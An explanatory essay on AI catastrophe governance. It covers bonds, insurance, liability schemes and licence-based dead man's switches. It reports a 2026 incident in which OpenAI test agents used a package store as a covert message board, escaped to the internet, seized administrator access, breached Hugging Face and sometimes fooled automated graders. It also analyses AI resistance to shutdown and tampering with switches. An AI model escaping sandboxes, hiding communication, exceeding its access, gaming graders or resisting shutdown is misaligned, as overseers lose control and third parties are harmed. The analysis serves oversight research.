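Investors in a catastrophe bond bear the loss from an AI disaster. Some economists and writers on AI risk would rather make the developer bear it and commit the money before any harm occurs. Liability law alone can't do this, because payment comes due only after the harm, and a judgment-proof company won't have enough money. Boyd (2002), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, therefore says that requiring potential polluters to show in advance that they could pay is an important complement to liability.

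### A deposit for the worst case

The simplest model is the refundable deposit on a glass bottle. The buyer pays a little extra and gets it back by returning the bottle. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) applied the idea to industrial pollution. A company would pay directly for the damage it was known to cause. It would also hand over an assurance bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. The money would earn interest in escrow. The company would get it back, with part of the interest, only by proving that the damage had not happened and would not happen. If damage did occur, the money would pay for repairs and compensation.

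An assurance bond is a performance bond whose size depends on the worst plausible case. It moves the burden of proof to the company. Regulators usually have to show that a product is dangerous before they restrict it, so the seller benefits when the risks are unknown. A bond makes the seller pay for that uncertainty, which gives it a reason to fund research. Victims don't have to prove carelessness either, because, as Smith points out in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, a company forfeits its bond when the specified outcome occurs, whoever was at fault.

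*The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) proposes a bond whose size does not depend on the probability of harm. Insurers can price the risk of a car crash because they know how often cars crash, but nobody knows how likely a newly invented chemical is to cause cancer in the people who live near the dump. When the probability is unknown, Costanza and Cornwell would take a deposit to cover the worst case and refund it in portions as evidence came in. A court-like body would settle disputes over refunds, using the latest independent science.

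Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, turns this into a rule for revising the bond. Let *E* be the expected damage from the familiar parts of an activity, and *C* the largest damage that anyone conjectures from the parts that have no precedent. The bond is

W = G(E + C)

where *G* is zero if no damage is in prospect and rises with the total. The regulator recalculates the bond at regular intervals, so research that rules out a feared outcome lowers *C* and releases money. If the escrow account pays interest at a rate *d* and the company could earn *r* elsewhere, the bond costs the company (*r* − *d*) · *W* a year. That yearly cost is what the company can reduce by showing that its product is safer than people feared.

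Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested the idea with a computer game in which each player ran a simulated firm for 60 years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first the firm paid an uncertain amount for environmental damage after it happened. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond with yearly refunds. In the preliminary results, players made more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But players always used the bond in the later part of the game, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The simulated firm also did not represent any real industry.

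For AI, the refund would probably be harder to arrange than the deposit. A factory that closes stops polluting, but copies of a trained model can stay in use for years, and a model that has behaved well so far may face new tasks or new attackers. A developer would never get its money back if the refund body required proof that no harm could ever follow, but a refund after one year without incident could come before the danger appeared.

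### One billion a year or one trillion at once

Suppose a developer's systems have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. For comparison, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the global cost of the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 at roughly $10 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion. A fair premium, equal to the average yearly loss, would be

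0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

A deposit covering the full harm would be $1 trillion, a thousand times as much, but the developer would get it back if nothing went wrong. The financial burden of each would depend on the developer's revenue.

| Developer's revenue a year | $1 billion premium | $1 trillion deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Twice the revenue | 2,000 years of revenue |
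| $10 billion | 10% of revenue | 100 years of revenue |
| $50 billion | 2% of revenue | 20 years of revenue |

The top row represents the smallest company that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover. A company in the bottom row could easily afford the fair premium, and probably a realistic one too, which would be $5–7 billion at the mark-up Reti and Weil assumed for their catastrophe bonds.

None of these companies could post the deposit. Costanza and Cornwell expected a bond to cost little on average, because the money keeps earning interest. But if the escrow account paid 4% and the developer could earn 10% by investing in its own business, a $1 trillion deposit would cost it $60 billion a year, more than the revenue of the company in the bottom row. Builders who need a performance bond often pay a specialised guarantor, called a surety, a fee of 1–5% of the bond instead of putting up the cash.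 At those rates the fee would be $10–50 billion, if any surety could guarantee that much. Requiring a deposit for the full harm would therefore effectively ban the development of systems this dangerous.

The premium and the deposit also encourage safety in different ways. A developer that halved its risk would save $500 million a year in fair premiums, but only if the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen. If the developer had deposited $1 trillion of its own money, it would gain from the lower risk even if no outsider could measure it. A developer that wrongly believed its systems were harmless would see no benefit in either arrangement and would regard the deposit as an expensive formality, but an insurer could at least charge it more.

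### Paying people for the risk they bear

An ordinary insurance policy against human extinction would be almost free, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Under a proposal called apocalypse insurance, the developer would instead make payments now to everyone it puts at risk, in return for their accepting the danger. The idea comes from a strict reading of free-market principles, on which gambling with other people's lives without paying them is a kind of theft.

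A developer would have to put up whatever sum people would accept for bearing the risk, so a more reckless developer would have to put up more. If each of 8 billion people wanted $1,000 to accept an extra 0.1% chance of dying this year, the total would be $8 trillion. Prediction markets, in which people bet money on future events, might be used to estimate the danger. A developer could offer part of its future earnings instead of cash, but if it still couldn't pay, it would have to make its systems far safer or stop.

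Supporters concede that no existing institution could collect and distribute such payments, and someone can support the idea while wanting governments simply to halt AI development. Paying people a going rate for risk also doesn't mean they have consented to it, because someone who would refuse at any price would still be in danger. The proposal is more useful as a standard of comparison, because it shows how much less than the full price of the risk a developer pays when it pays only for harm that a court can measure afterwards.

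### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who later wrote the catastrophe-bond proposal with Reti, would collect some of that missing price through tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. His Noema essay on the plan, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would be unable to pay the damages, even with the largest plausible insurance policy.

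One of the two legal changes Weil wants is strict liability, under which victims need not prove that the company was careless. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of the plan, explains that American plaintiffs must now point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and that not building the system doesn't count as one. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil wants courts or state legislatures to extend it to the training of unpredictable AI systems.

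The other change concerns punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. Weil would add them when an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate but related to a catastrophe too large to insure. In a simplified example, suppose the uninsurable catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, and related smaller incidents happen once every two years on average. Each incident would have to carry $2 billion in punitive damages for the developer to bear the full expected cost. If such incidents happened only once in 50 years, each would have to carry $50 billion, which might bankrupt the developer and again leave it bearing less than the full expected cost.

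Weil accepts that his framework deters poorly when developers expect few near misses. He also recognizes that a company might suppress the small failures that serve as warnings and leave the large danger in place. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. This condition is sensible, but juries would have to judge a technical question on which researchers disagree.

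American law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and no court has based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses sending part of each award to an AI safety fund. Other writers would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulators act. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the core problem directly.

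The economist Robin Hanson gives a formula for a similar charge in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, and wants a rule that would cost little if he is right and help a great deal if he is wrong. He expects many near misses for every real disaster, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. The system's owner would owe

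D = (M + H) · F^N

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It worked on a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
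- It stole property from someone other than its owner.

Hanson leaves *M* and *F* open. Suppose *M* is $100 million, *F* is 2, and the victims lose $20 million. The owner would owe $120 million if none of the conditions were present, $1.9 billion if four were, and about $31 billion if all eight were. If *F* were 3, the last figure would be about $787 billion, so the choice of multiplier could easily affect the amount owed more than the harm does.

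Because of *M*, a near miss that hurts hardly anyone still costs the owner a lot. The formula is meant to do this, but the law would then have to define which harms count. Many ordinary AI agents meet the second and third conditions, so with the same values, an agent that lost a customer $500 while booking a holiday could cost its owner $400 million. Hanson intends the rule only for "certain AI-mediated harms" and doesn't say which.

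Owners at substantial risk of such claims would have to carry insurance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known believer in the foom scenario, said the rule could help if governments enforced it worldwide.

### Fining people for the attempt

Weil and Hanson would both wait until someone is harmed. Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes legal deterrents to extreme risks, proposes acting earlier by fining people for the dangerous work itself. The proposal adapts another of Hanson's ideas, the fine-insured bounty. A law would ban certain kinds of development and set an enormous fine for each. The first person to expose a violation would collect the fine, and compulsory insurance would guarantee that it could be paid.

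A laboratory's insurer and employees would then both have a financial reason to watch it. The insurer, which would pay the fine if the laboratory couldn't, would audit it closely and raise the premium at any sign of trouble. Employees could become rich by reporting the laboratory. Hanson's original version would apply to crime in general. Extinction Bounties describes enforcement that strong as too harsh for everyday offences and proposes it only for threats to human survival.

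The scheme depends on the size of the fine, which Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* sets in two incompatible ways. It matches fines to the potential harm of a catastrophe in one place and to the expected harm in another. For the developer with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the potential harm is $1 trillion and the expected harm in one year is $1 billion. An insurer might well be able to pay a $1 billion fine but could not pay $1 trillion, so the guarantee of payment would fail. The site also favors leaving the definition of banned work "a little fuzzy", which would make it hard for insurers to set premiums. Employees who could win a fortune by reporting one another might also stop discussing safety problems openly.

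### Government as the last insurer

If private insurers won't cover the largest risks, the government could. The US government already backs insurance for terrorism and nuclear power. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) points out that governments are exposed to disasters anyway, because they can't credibly promise to refuse relief to the victims. He argues that governments should charge for this protection in advance.

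Trout's programme would be compulsory for anyone training an AI model above a certain size. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover their liability for a disaster. The fee would rise with the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Trout contrasts this with the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government cover, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully.

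To estimate the danger, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each type of disaster was. Using a technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum, it would pay experts for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. If the experts predict that 10% of them will put the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000, and 20% actually do, those 20% receive a bonus. Anyone who sincerely holds a view has some evidence that others hold it too, so experts can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others are honest.

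A developer would still want to understate the danger to lower its fee. The government could leave out that developer's answers when setting its fee and make independent experts the large majority of respondents. These measures would encourage honesty, but the experts could still be wrong, and if nearly all of them shared the same mistake, the survey would reward them for it. The fee would also need to reflect each developer's safeguards, because a fee based mainly on computation would have the same weakness as the nuclear fees.

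Trout would spend the money on safety research, using a matching rule that favours projects with many backers. Under the standard version of the rule, a project that received $1 million from each of ten developers would end up with $100 million, but one that received $10 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This should direct more money to research that helps the whole industry.

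Trout prefers a fee to Weil's punitive damages because courts would estimate the uninsurable risk inconsistently, and a developer might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety work. An advantage of Weil's plan is that a court starts from something that has gone wrong, while the survey relies on opinion. Trout concedes that governments are also judgment-proof for human extinction. For that risk, the fee would work as a tax on dangerous training and would compensate nobody.

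| Proposal | Who pays, and when | Basis for the sum | If the developer can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance bond | The developer, before it starts | The worst plausible harm | It may not start |
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer, to everyone at risk, in advance | What people would accept to bear the risk | It must stop |
| Weil's punitive damages | The developer or its insurer, after a smaller harm | The expected cost of the related catastrophe | The insurer pays up to the policy limit |
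| Hanson's formula | The system's owner or its insurer, after a near miss | The harm, multiplied for each warning sign | The insurer pays up to the policy limit |
| Fine-insured bounty | The offender or its insurer, once someone exposes the work | The potential or expected harm, depending on the version | The insurer pays |
| Government insurance | The developer, for each training run | A survey of experts | It may not train |

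### No cover, no permission

Each of these charges works better if the developer must show before it begins that it can pay. Weil would let a company train or deploy an advanced system only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The required cover would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities, based on what the company expected before training and what tests had found before deployment. Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave in February, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), shows that he still treats this requirement as a main part of his framework.

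Requiring developers to carry insurance gives a second decision-maker, the insurer, money to lose. This matters most when a company's leaders underestimate the danger or don't expect any near misses, because the threat of later damages won't deter them. The requirement could also make authorisation subject to regular renewal. If a licence to operate a system lasted only as long as a one-year insurance policy, the system would have to stop whenever no insurer was willing to renew.

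An insurer is more careful when its policy has a higher limit. Like a judgment-proof company, an insurer that covers only the first $10 billion of a $1 trillion disaster has no reason to care about the other $990 billion. But policies with higher limits may not exist. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on shared data and standards.

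Until then, a large requirement would stop any developer that couldn't cover itself. One writer, responding to Hanson in a piece also called *Foom Liability*, at first saw compulsory liability as close to a total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause. The writer now wants the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance against $10–100 billion of damage, arguing that whoever bears the cost will study the risk more carefully than politicians would.

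### Whether only the giants could pay

Any large bond or insurance requirement favours rich companies. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) lists a shortage of ready cash among the main obstacles to environmental bonds, along with moral hazard and legal restrictions. In AI, a requirement that only a few technology companies could meet might protect them from equally careful competitors.

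Costanza and Cornwell accept that their bond would favour large businesses, but call this "exactly the desired effect". They argue that a company that can't bear the cost of its own accidents should not be able to pass that cost to the public. Small companies could post a bond jointly, or choose safer work that needed only a small one. Weil's version would burden small companies less, because a start-up building a modest model would need little cover.

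The reply rebuts the claim that bonds are unfair to companies taking risks they couldn't pay for. It doesn't show that the companies left in the market would be the safest, since having a lot of money is no evidence of good engineering. Pooling would help with this. Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer that belongs to the AI companies it covers and charges each according to its risk. He warns that otherwise the biggest companies will insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, while smaller competitors go without cover or pay far too much. He suggests that if the companies failed to form a mutual, the government could require them to hold catastrophe cover and push insurers into a joint pool to supply it.

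### Setting a price without knowing the odds

The other common objection is that nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster, so any premium would be a guess. Experts could reasonably defend a yearly chance of 0.01% or 1%, which would make the fair premium in the example $100 million or $10 billion, respectively.

Perrings answers that an assurance bond can be set without knowing the probability of a loss. The bond starts at the largest conjectured loss and falls as research removes the uncertainty. This works when the worst-case loss is limited. But no sum of money matches human extinction, so if that is the worst conjecture, somebody would have to choose a lower figure for reasons that have little to do with the science.

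Trout defends insurance premiums with evidence from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This proved roughly right, whereas the latest government report at the time had estimated once every 20,000. Trout also argues that a premium that ignores each company's precautions is still useful if the total is about right for the industry, because it would rise as companies trained and deployed more, and so would slow a race between them.

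The nuclear record shows that people with money at stake can make good estimates from little data. But at about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, a hundred reactors would have one about every four years, often enough to expose a bad estimate. An AI disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance would happen about once in a thousand years, and AI systems change every few months. Insurers could check their estimates for smaller AI accidents against the accidents that occur, but they would have to extrapolate to the trillion-dollar ones.

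## Whether a shutdown would reach the systems that matter in time

Bonds and insurance may discourage a developer from building something dangerous, but they can't halt a system that is already doing harm. Supporters of dead man's switches claim that a default shutdown can halt such a system even if nobody has noticed it, because the shutdown stops any system whose permission to run hasn't been renewed.

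A dead man's switch is appealing because it could stop systems that their operator has overlooked. OpenAI overlooked one after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff found evidence on 20 July 2026 that the agents were the company's own, and by 23 July they had reported every job using that family of models shut down. On 29 July they found another version of the model still running with little traffic. If each version had needed daily permission to run and OpenAI had stopped granting it on 20 July, that version would have stopped by 21 July without anyone having to find it. With weekly permission, it would have stopped by 27 July, two days before staff found it.

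The permission would have to be for a specific model, though, because a licence for a chip lets the chip run anything. OpenAI would probably have kept renewing licences for chips that were also doing other research.

Critics doubt that such a scheme would cover enough of the world's chips, that reviewers would know when to refuse, and that a capable AI system would let the switch work.

### Chips outside the scheme

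Offline licensing affects only chips that have the licence check, whether built in at the factory or added by an update. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that the world's AI chips had the computing power of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s on 31 March 2026. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Even at 100,000 H100s per cluster, the existing stock could in principle supply about 200 clusters.

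A regulator could easily find the owners of most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its *AI chips* page shows that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If those five companies installed a licence check on all their chips, roughly 6 million H100-equivalents elsewhere would still lack one. But Petrie's case for a firmware update rests mainly on documents about Nvidia's H100, and Google and Amazon also use their own chips.

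Even if old chips never got the check, their share of the total would shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the world's stock grows at the same rate, every new chip has the check, and no old chip wears out. After *t* years, the share without the check is

1 ÷ 2.5^t

which is 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. The amount of unlicensed computing power would stay the same, however, and it grows every month until the scheme starts. At this rate, a delay of 18 months, the shortest development time in the estimate that Ansari cites, would raise it from 20 million to about 80 million H100-equivalents.

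For frontier training, the share of chips outside the scheme matters more than their number, because developers keep moving to bigger clusters. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of old chips that can train a frontier model today will probably be too small to do so in a few years. But it could still train a model as capable as today's, or a better one if algorithms improve, and it could run finished models for as long as the chips last, so for ordinary use the number of chips outside the scheme matters more.

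A chip with a working licence check stops wherever it is, so smuggled chips are a smaller problem than they might seem. The harder case is chips smuggled before the check existed, because their owners are unlikely to install an update that adds it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median was about 3% of the world's stock but a third of China's, and about as much as xAI had. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

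Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Smuggled chips may be concentrated enough to train a large model. Two alleged schemes account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

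An American scheme would not cover chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal on paper to about 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, an essential component, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

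Even so, 880,000 H100-equivalents would fill eight clusters of 100,000, so Chinese companies could keep training large models during an American shutdown, though from well behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An American switch could therefore delay a dangerous model, but preventing one for good would require China to take part.

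### Models and agents that can move

Counting chips doesn't help much once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then run the model on any suitable chips, including those outside the scheme. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company, supports a shutdown law in principle but says it would control providers and not criminals, who could use open or foreign copies.

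Agents can also switch models. The law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that an agent consists of a language model and a harness, a small program that gives the model a memory and a role. If one provider cuts off the harness, it can send its requests to another provider, or to a Chinese model if no American one is available. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked.

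A switch can be useful without such a guarantee. If the danger comes from one unusually capable model, an agent that has to use a weaker one instead becomes less dangerous. Nguyen's objection is stronger when several models have similar abilities. At Hugging Face, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, repeated part of the attack. Withdrawing permission from the research model alone might not have ended the attack.

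Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, as Marlin points out. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access.

### What reviewers would have known before the Hugging Face breach

Renewals protect people only if the reviewer would refuse one when something is wrong. The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of this because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards and tried to isolate the test environment from the internet.

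The warning signs began in May, when agents working on separate training tasks started leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, dealt with the flaws they knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

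By 8 July, agents were online again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible.

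Renewed authorisation would have forced someone to make a decision on fixed dates. Suppose a sign of trouble appears *D* days before the harm, and each permission lasts *T* days. If renewal dates fall at random, the chance that at least one comes up in time is

D ÷ T

or 100% if *D* is at least as long as *T*. The table applies this to the breach, with a month counted as 30 days.

| Sign of trouble | Days before the breach began | Daily renewal | Weekly renewal | Monthly renewal |
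|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents have reached the internet | 46 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 27 June: a security alert | 14 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| 5 July: staff find the store compromised | 6 | 100% | 86% | 20% |
| 8 July: agents are online again | 3 | 100% | 43% | 10% |

These are only the chances that a reviewer would have had to decide in time, and the reviewer could still have decided wrongly. OpenAI's staff decided in time twice, on 27 June and again before 7 July, and let the work continue both times. The restart on 7 July was in effect a renewal by staff who had missed the problem.

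Suppose the renewal period had begun with that restart, and reviewers had known only what OpenAI's leaders knew. They would have had no reason to refuse a daily renewal until the alert on 19 July, so they would have approved renewals on all three days of the attack. A weekly renewal would have come up on 14 July, the day after the attack ended, and again on 21 July, when OpenAI had already stopped the tests. A monthly renewal would have come up in August. A reviewer who spotted the agents' internet access on 8 July could have refused renewal in time to prevent the breach only under the daily schedule.

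Frequent checks also add little if they all miss the same things. Anthropic's monitors repeatedly missed the same simulated attacks, so a reviewer who relied on them would probably have missed those attacks even with daily checks.

A renewal might have helped more by informing the decision-makers. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why the agents' messages mattered, although another team had seen agents using the board in May. If staff had needed to list every unexplained alert and unauthorised connection before restarting the tests, the reviewer would have seen the May sightings and the June alert together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, so even a full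 list might not have led to a refusal.

There is some evidence that a better check was possible. OpenAI later tested records of the incident with an automated reviewer that it offers to customers, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it already knew what the reviewer needed to find. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so the independent evidence leaves out the earlier decisions to continue.

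A default shutdown works without anyone detecting a problem if the overseers are locked out, can't agree, or have lost track of a copy. But if they are able to renew the permission and believe that all is well, they will renew it, and the shutdown will not happen.

Commercial pressure makes this more likely. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that people have little reason to use a kill switch if they aren't liable for the damage that results from not using it. A company in that position would also have little reason to deny itself a renewal, which strengthens the case for an outside reviewer.

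### Systems with a reason to stay on

A switch may also fail because the AI system interferes with it to keep pursuing its goal. Conitzer illustrates this worry with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without fearing death, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent a shutdown if it is intelligent enough to recognise that being switched off on the way would make it fail.

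The argument applies most clearly to a machine that plans well and pursues only one goal. Conitzer notes that a language model's output depends on more than its instructions. He also cites an experiment in which game-playing programs, trained to seek out new things, learned to avoid dying because its only effect was to return them to the start of the game, which had become too familiar. Self-preservation was a by-product of seeking novelty, but avoiding death in a game is far from disabling a switch.

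The Hugging Face incident is more relevant evidence, though still indirect. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. When agents couldn't solve a task as intended, they often looked for a way around the controls. An expiring permission might be a similar obstacle to an agent with a long task to finish. On the other hand, OpenAI found little evidence that its models tried to thwart human reviewers, though they sometimes tried to fool automated graders.

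Renewals could give a system new incentives. A system with access to its permission's end date can calculate how long it has to act. If it is trying to keep running, the easiest way may be to look safe to the reviewer, which would make the reviewer's ability to detect problems even more important.

Conitzer proposes to remove the motive to resist shutdown by making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second. The system does the work if it is too weak to shut itself down, and switches itself off if it is more powerful than its developers expected.

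The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. Designers would make the outer sandbox as hard to escape as possible. They would deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system escape it, and put a shutdown button just outside it. If they worried about unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a public web page that shut the system down as soon as it visited, and tell the system about the page.

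He also sketches a proof that this could work. Represent a system's abilities as a list of scores, and let *c* be any list that would make it dangerous. Assume that for every *c* there is a lower list *a* for which all of the following hold:

- Any system with abilities of at least *a* can escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test a system with abilities *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, before they try anything stronger.
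- That system will immediately escape the inner sandbox and press the button.
- Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

Nobody would then ever build a system with abilities *c*, because developers would already have stopped at *b*. Conitzer admits these assumptions are strong, and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it is to make the plan foolproof. The plan would work only if designers anticipated every dangerous ability and no new model were far more capable than the one before. Training is also imprecise, so a system might only appear to have the goal its designers intended. Even a system with the intended goal might cause great damage to make sure it stayed off.

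The events of July give particular reason to doubt that developers would stop. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of an internal service. Another danger, which Conitzer recognises, is that a company whose expensive new model kept switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

The plan could also conflict with renewed authorisation. If a system had the goal of being shut down, it might deliberately alarm the reviewers so that they refused to renew its permission. One of Conitzer's variants might help. In it, the developer promises to shut the system down once it has done its other work reasonably well, which would give the system a reason to cooperate if it believed the promise.

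Supporters of dead man's switches usually reply that the switch is meant only for systems short of superintelligence. They argue that current models can't hide all their deception, so a switch might stop a dangerous one before anyone builds a system that could defeat the switch. Critics answer that the switch works only if a hostile system can't copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to copy it, and that anyone who could guarantee this would not need the switch.

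A switch could still help if copying were only slow or difficult, so the critics ask for too much. But the breach suggests that supporters may have less time than they hope. On 19 July, agents far from superintelligent gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They might have been able to tamper with a timer that ran as ordinary software there. A check inside the chip, or a mechanical timer on the power supply, would probably have been harder to reach.

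### What would settle each doubt

Whether a shutdown would cover enough chips depends on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions how the requirements of frontier AI are changing and which computing resources would need government monitoring after a halt. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s, a scheme could miss several million chips scattered among small owners and still work. If it takes 1,000, or if the danger comes from running models that people have already downloaded, no realistic scheme would cover enough. To help estimate coverage, one large cloud company could install a licence check on its existing chips as a trial, and inspectors could count the chips on which it worked and those the company couldn't account for.

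Researchers could test the reviewers by replaying real incidents. They would cut the records off at successive dates, mix them with records of harmless work, and ask reviewers who didn't know the outcome whether they would renew. The results would show how often each type of check missed a danger and how often it stopped safe work. The Hugging Face records would be a good place to start if OpenAI let outsiders see those from May and June as well. Because the incident is now well known, reviewers would need to come from outside the field or work from disguised records.

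Whether models would resist a shutdown is harder to settle. Developers could give models long tasks in a sealed environment, let their permission to run expire halfway through, and record whether more capable models were more likely to interfere with the shutdown. A clear case of interference would justify the worry for that kind of system. If no model interfered, the result would be reassuring about the models tested, but a more capable model might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

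## What a default shutdown can break, and who could abuse it

A dead man's switch can also fail by stopping a system that nobody meant to stop. A licensed chip halts when its permission runs out, whether a regulator refused to renew it or an office forgot to send the renewal. As people come to rely on AI, an accidental stop does more damage, and anyone who can cause a stop on purpose gains more power over everyone else.

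### The certificate that shut down a phone network

AI companies have no record of running chips on expiring licences, but the software industry has long used digital certificates, which work similarly. A certificate is a signed file that confirms the identity of a device or program and expires on a fixed date. On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. The software failed, and O2's customers lost their data services.

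The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the telecoms regulator Ofcom. Smaller operators that used O2's network, such as Tesco Mobile, also lost service. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported problems for some NHS trusts, London's transport timetables and SoftBank's customers in Japan. Daffron and Quantrill's *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (2018) reported effects in more than 11 countries. O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson, according to ITPro's *O2 outage*.

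O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took around 12 hours. Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the program. O2 then restored service in stages to keep returning traffic from overloading the network. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps beforehand. Nobody had warned O2 about the hardcoded certificate, and its tests were not designed to find that kind of error.

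An AI company would at least know when its licences expired, and frequent renewals would give its staff practice. But one missed expiry date disrupted O2's service for most of a day, and a large AI service might also need a slow, staged restart.

### How long a permission should last

Suppose each renewal has a chance *f* of failing by accident, and a system needs *n* renewals a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false shutdown in a year is

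1 − (1 − f)^n

The table uses a failure rate of 0.1% per renewal. The figures in the last column apply if the regulator withdraws permission at a random moment and the operator holds no spare licences.

| Renewal period | Renewals a year | Chance of a false shutdown in a year | Average time a system keeps running after the regulator withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 8,760 | More than 99.9% | 30 minutes |
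| One day | 365 | 31% | 12 hours |
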